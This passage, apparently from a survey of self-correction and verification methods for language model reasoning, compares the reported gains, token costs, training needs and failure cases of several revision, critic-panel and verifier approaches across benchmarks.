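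Gains from training don't always carry over from one task to another. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), training raised one model's recovery rate on science questions from about 29% to about 51%. The paper's training method lowered a different model's recovery rate on coding problems but improved its fresh attempts. The recovery rate may have fallen because the remaining errors were fewer but harder. The paper also reports how often a model repeats a wrong answer, which most studies of revision don't. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adds that training on a model's own revisions works only if the model makes more useful corrections than harmful ones.

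### What the checks cost, and what gets past them

Song estimates that a review in a new session uses about 5,000 tokens, while the conversation that produced the work may contain over 50,000. Double-Checker's smaller model wrote 13,500 tokens for its first answer on AIME 2024 and 24,900 after three rounds of revision. Shen and Yao's method used about 2.7 times as many tokens as plain reasoning, even on GPQA-Diamond, where it almost never called the panel. Much of the increase must therefore come from finding the early answer. Zhang's rules for choosing which answers to revise could reduce token use, but they need training too.

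The planner and the document checker require more work up front. Liu and colleagues used 24,000 training examples, and their method needs a formal description of every problem. Kwon and colleagues have to train a verifier and call it after every step.

Adding critics doesn't necessarily reduce shared blind spots. When Shen and Yao enlarged their panel from three models to five, it made the same number of correct decisions on two sets of questions and one fewer on a third. Their panel also never reviews an error that the answering model keeps from the middle of its reasoning to the end, much as confident errors are not debated in *Thinking Like a Clinician*.

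An outside check can also be wrong, as when the evaluator rejected the answer "Stone Brewing Co." VAL can prove that a plan works under the rules it is given, but the plan may still fail if those rules leave out a closed road. Kwon and colleagues found that adding training examples with unsupported reasoning lowered accuracy with their verifier by 2.6 points. Some models repeated an error even after receiving a correct diagnosis and explicit advice.

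Good answers are most at risk when the model is already strong. With the document verifier, GPT-5.4 mini's average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, but its accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 82% to 80%. With only 100 questions, that drop could be due to chance.
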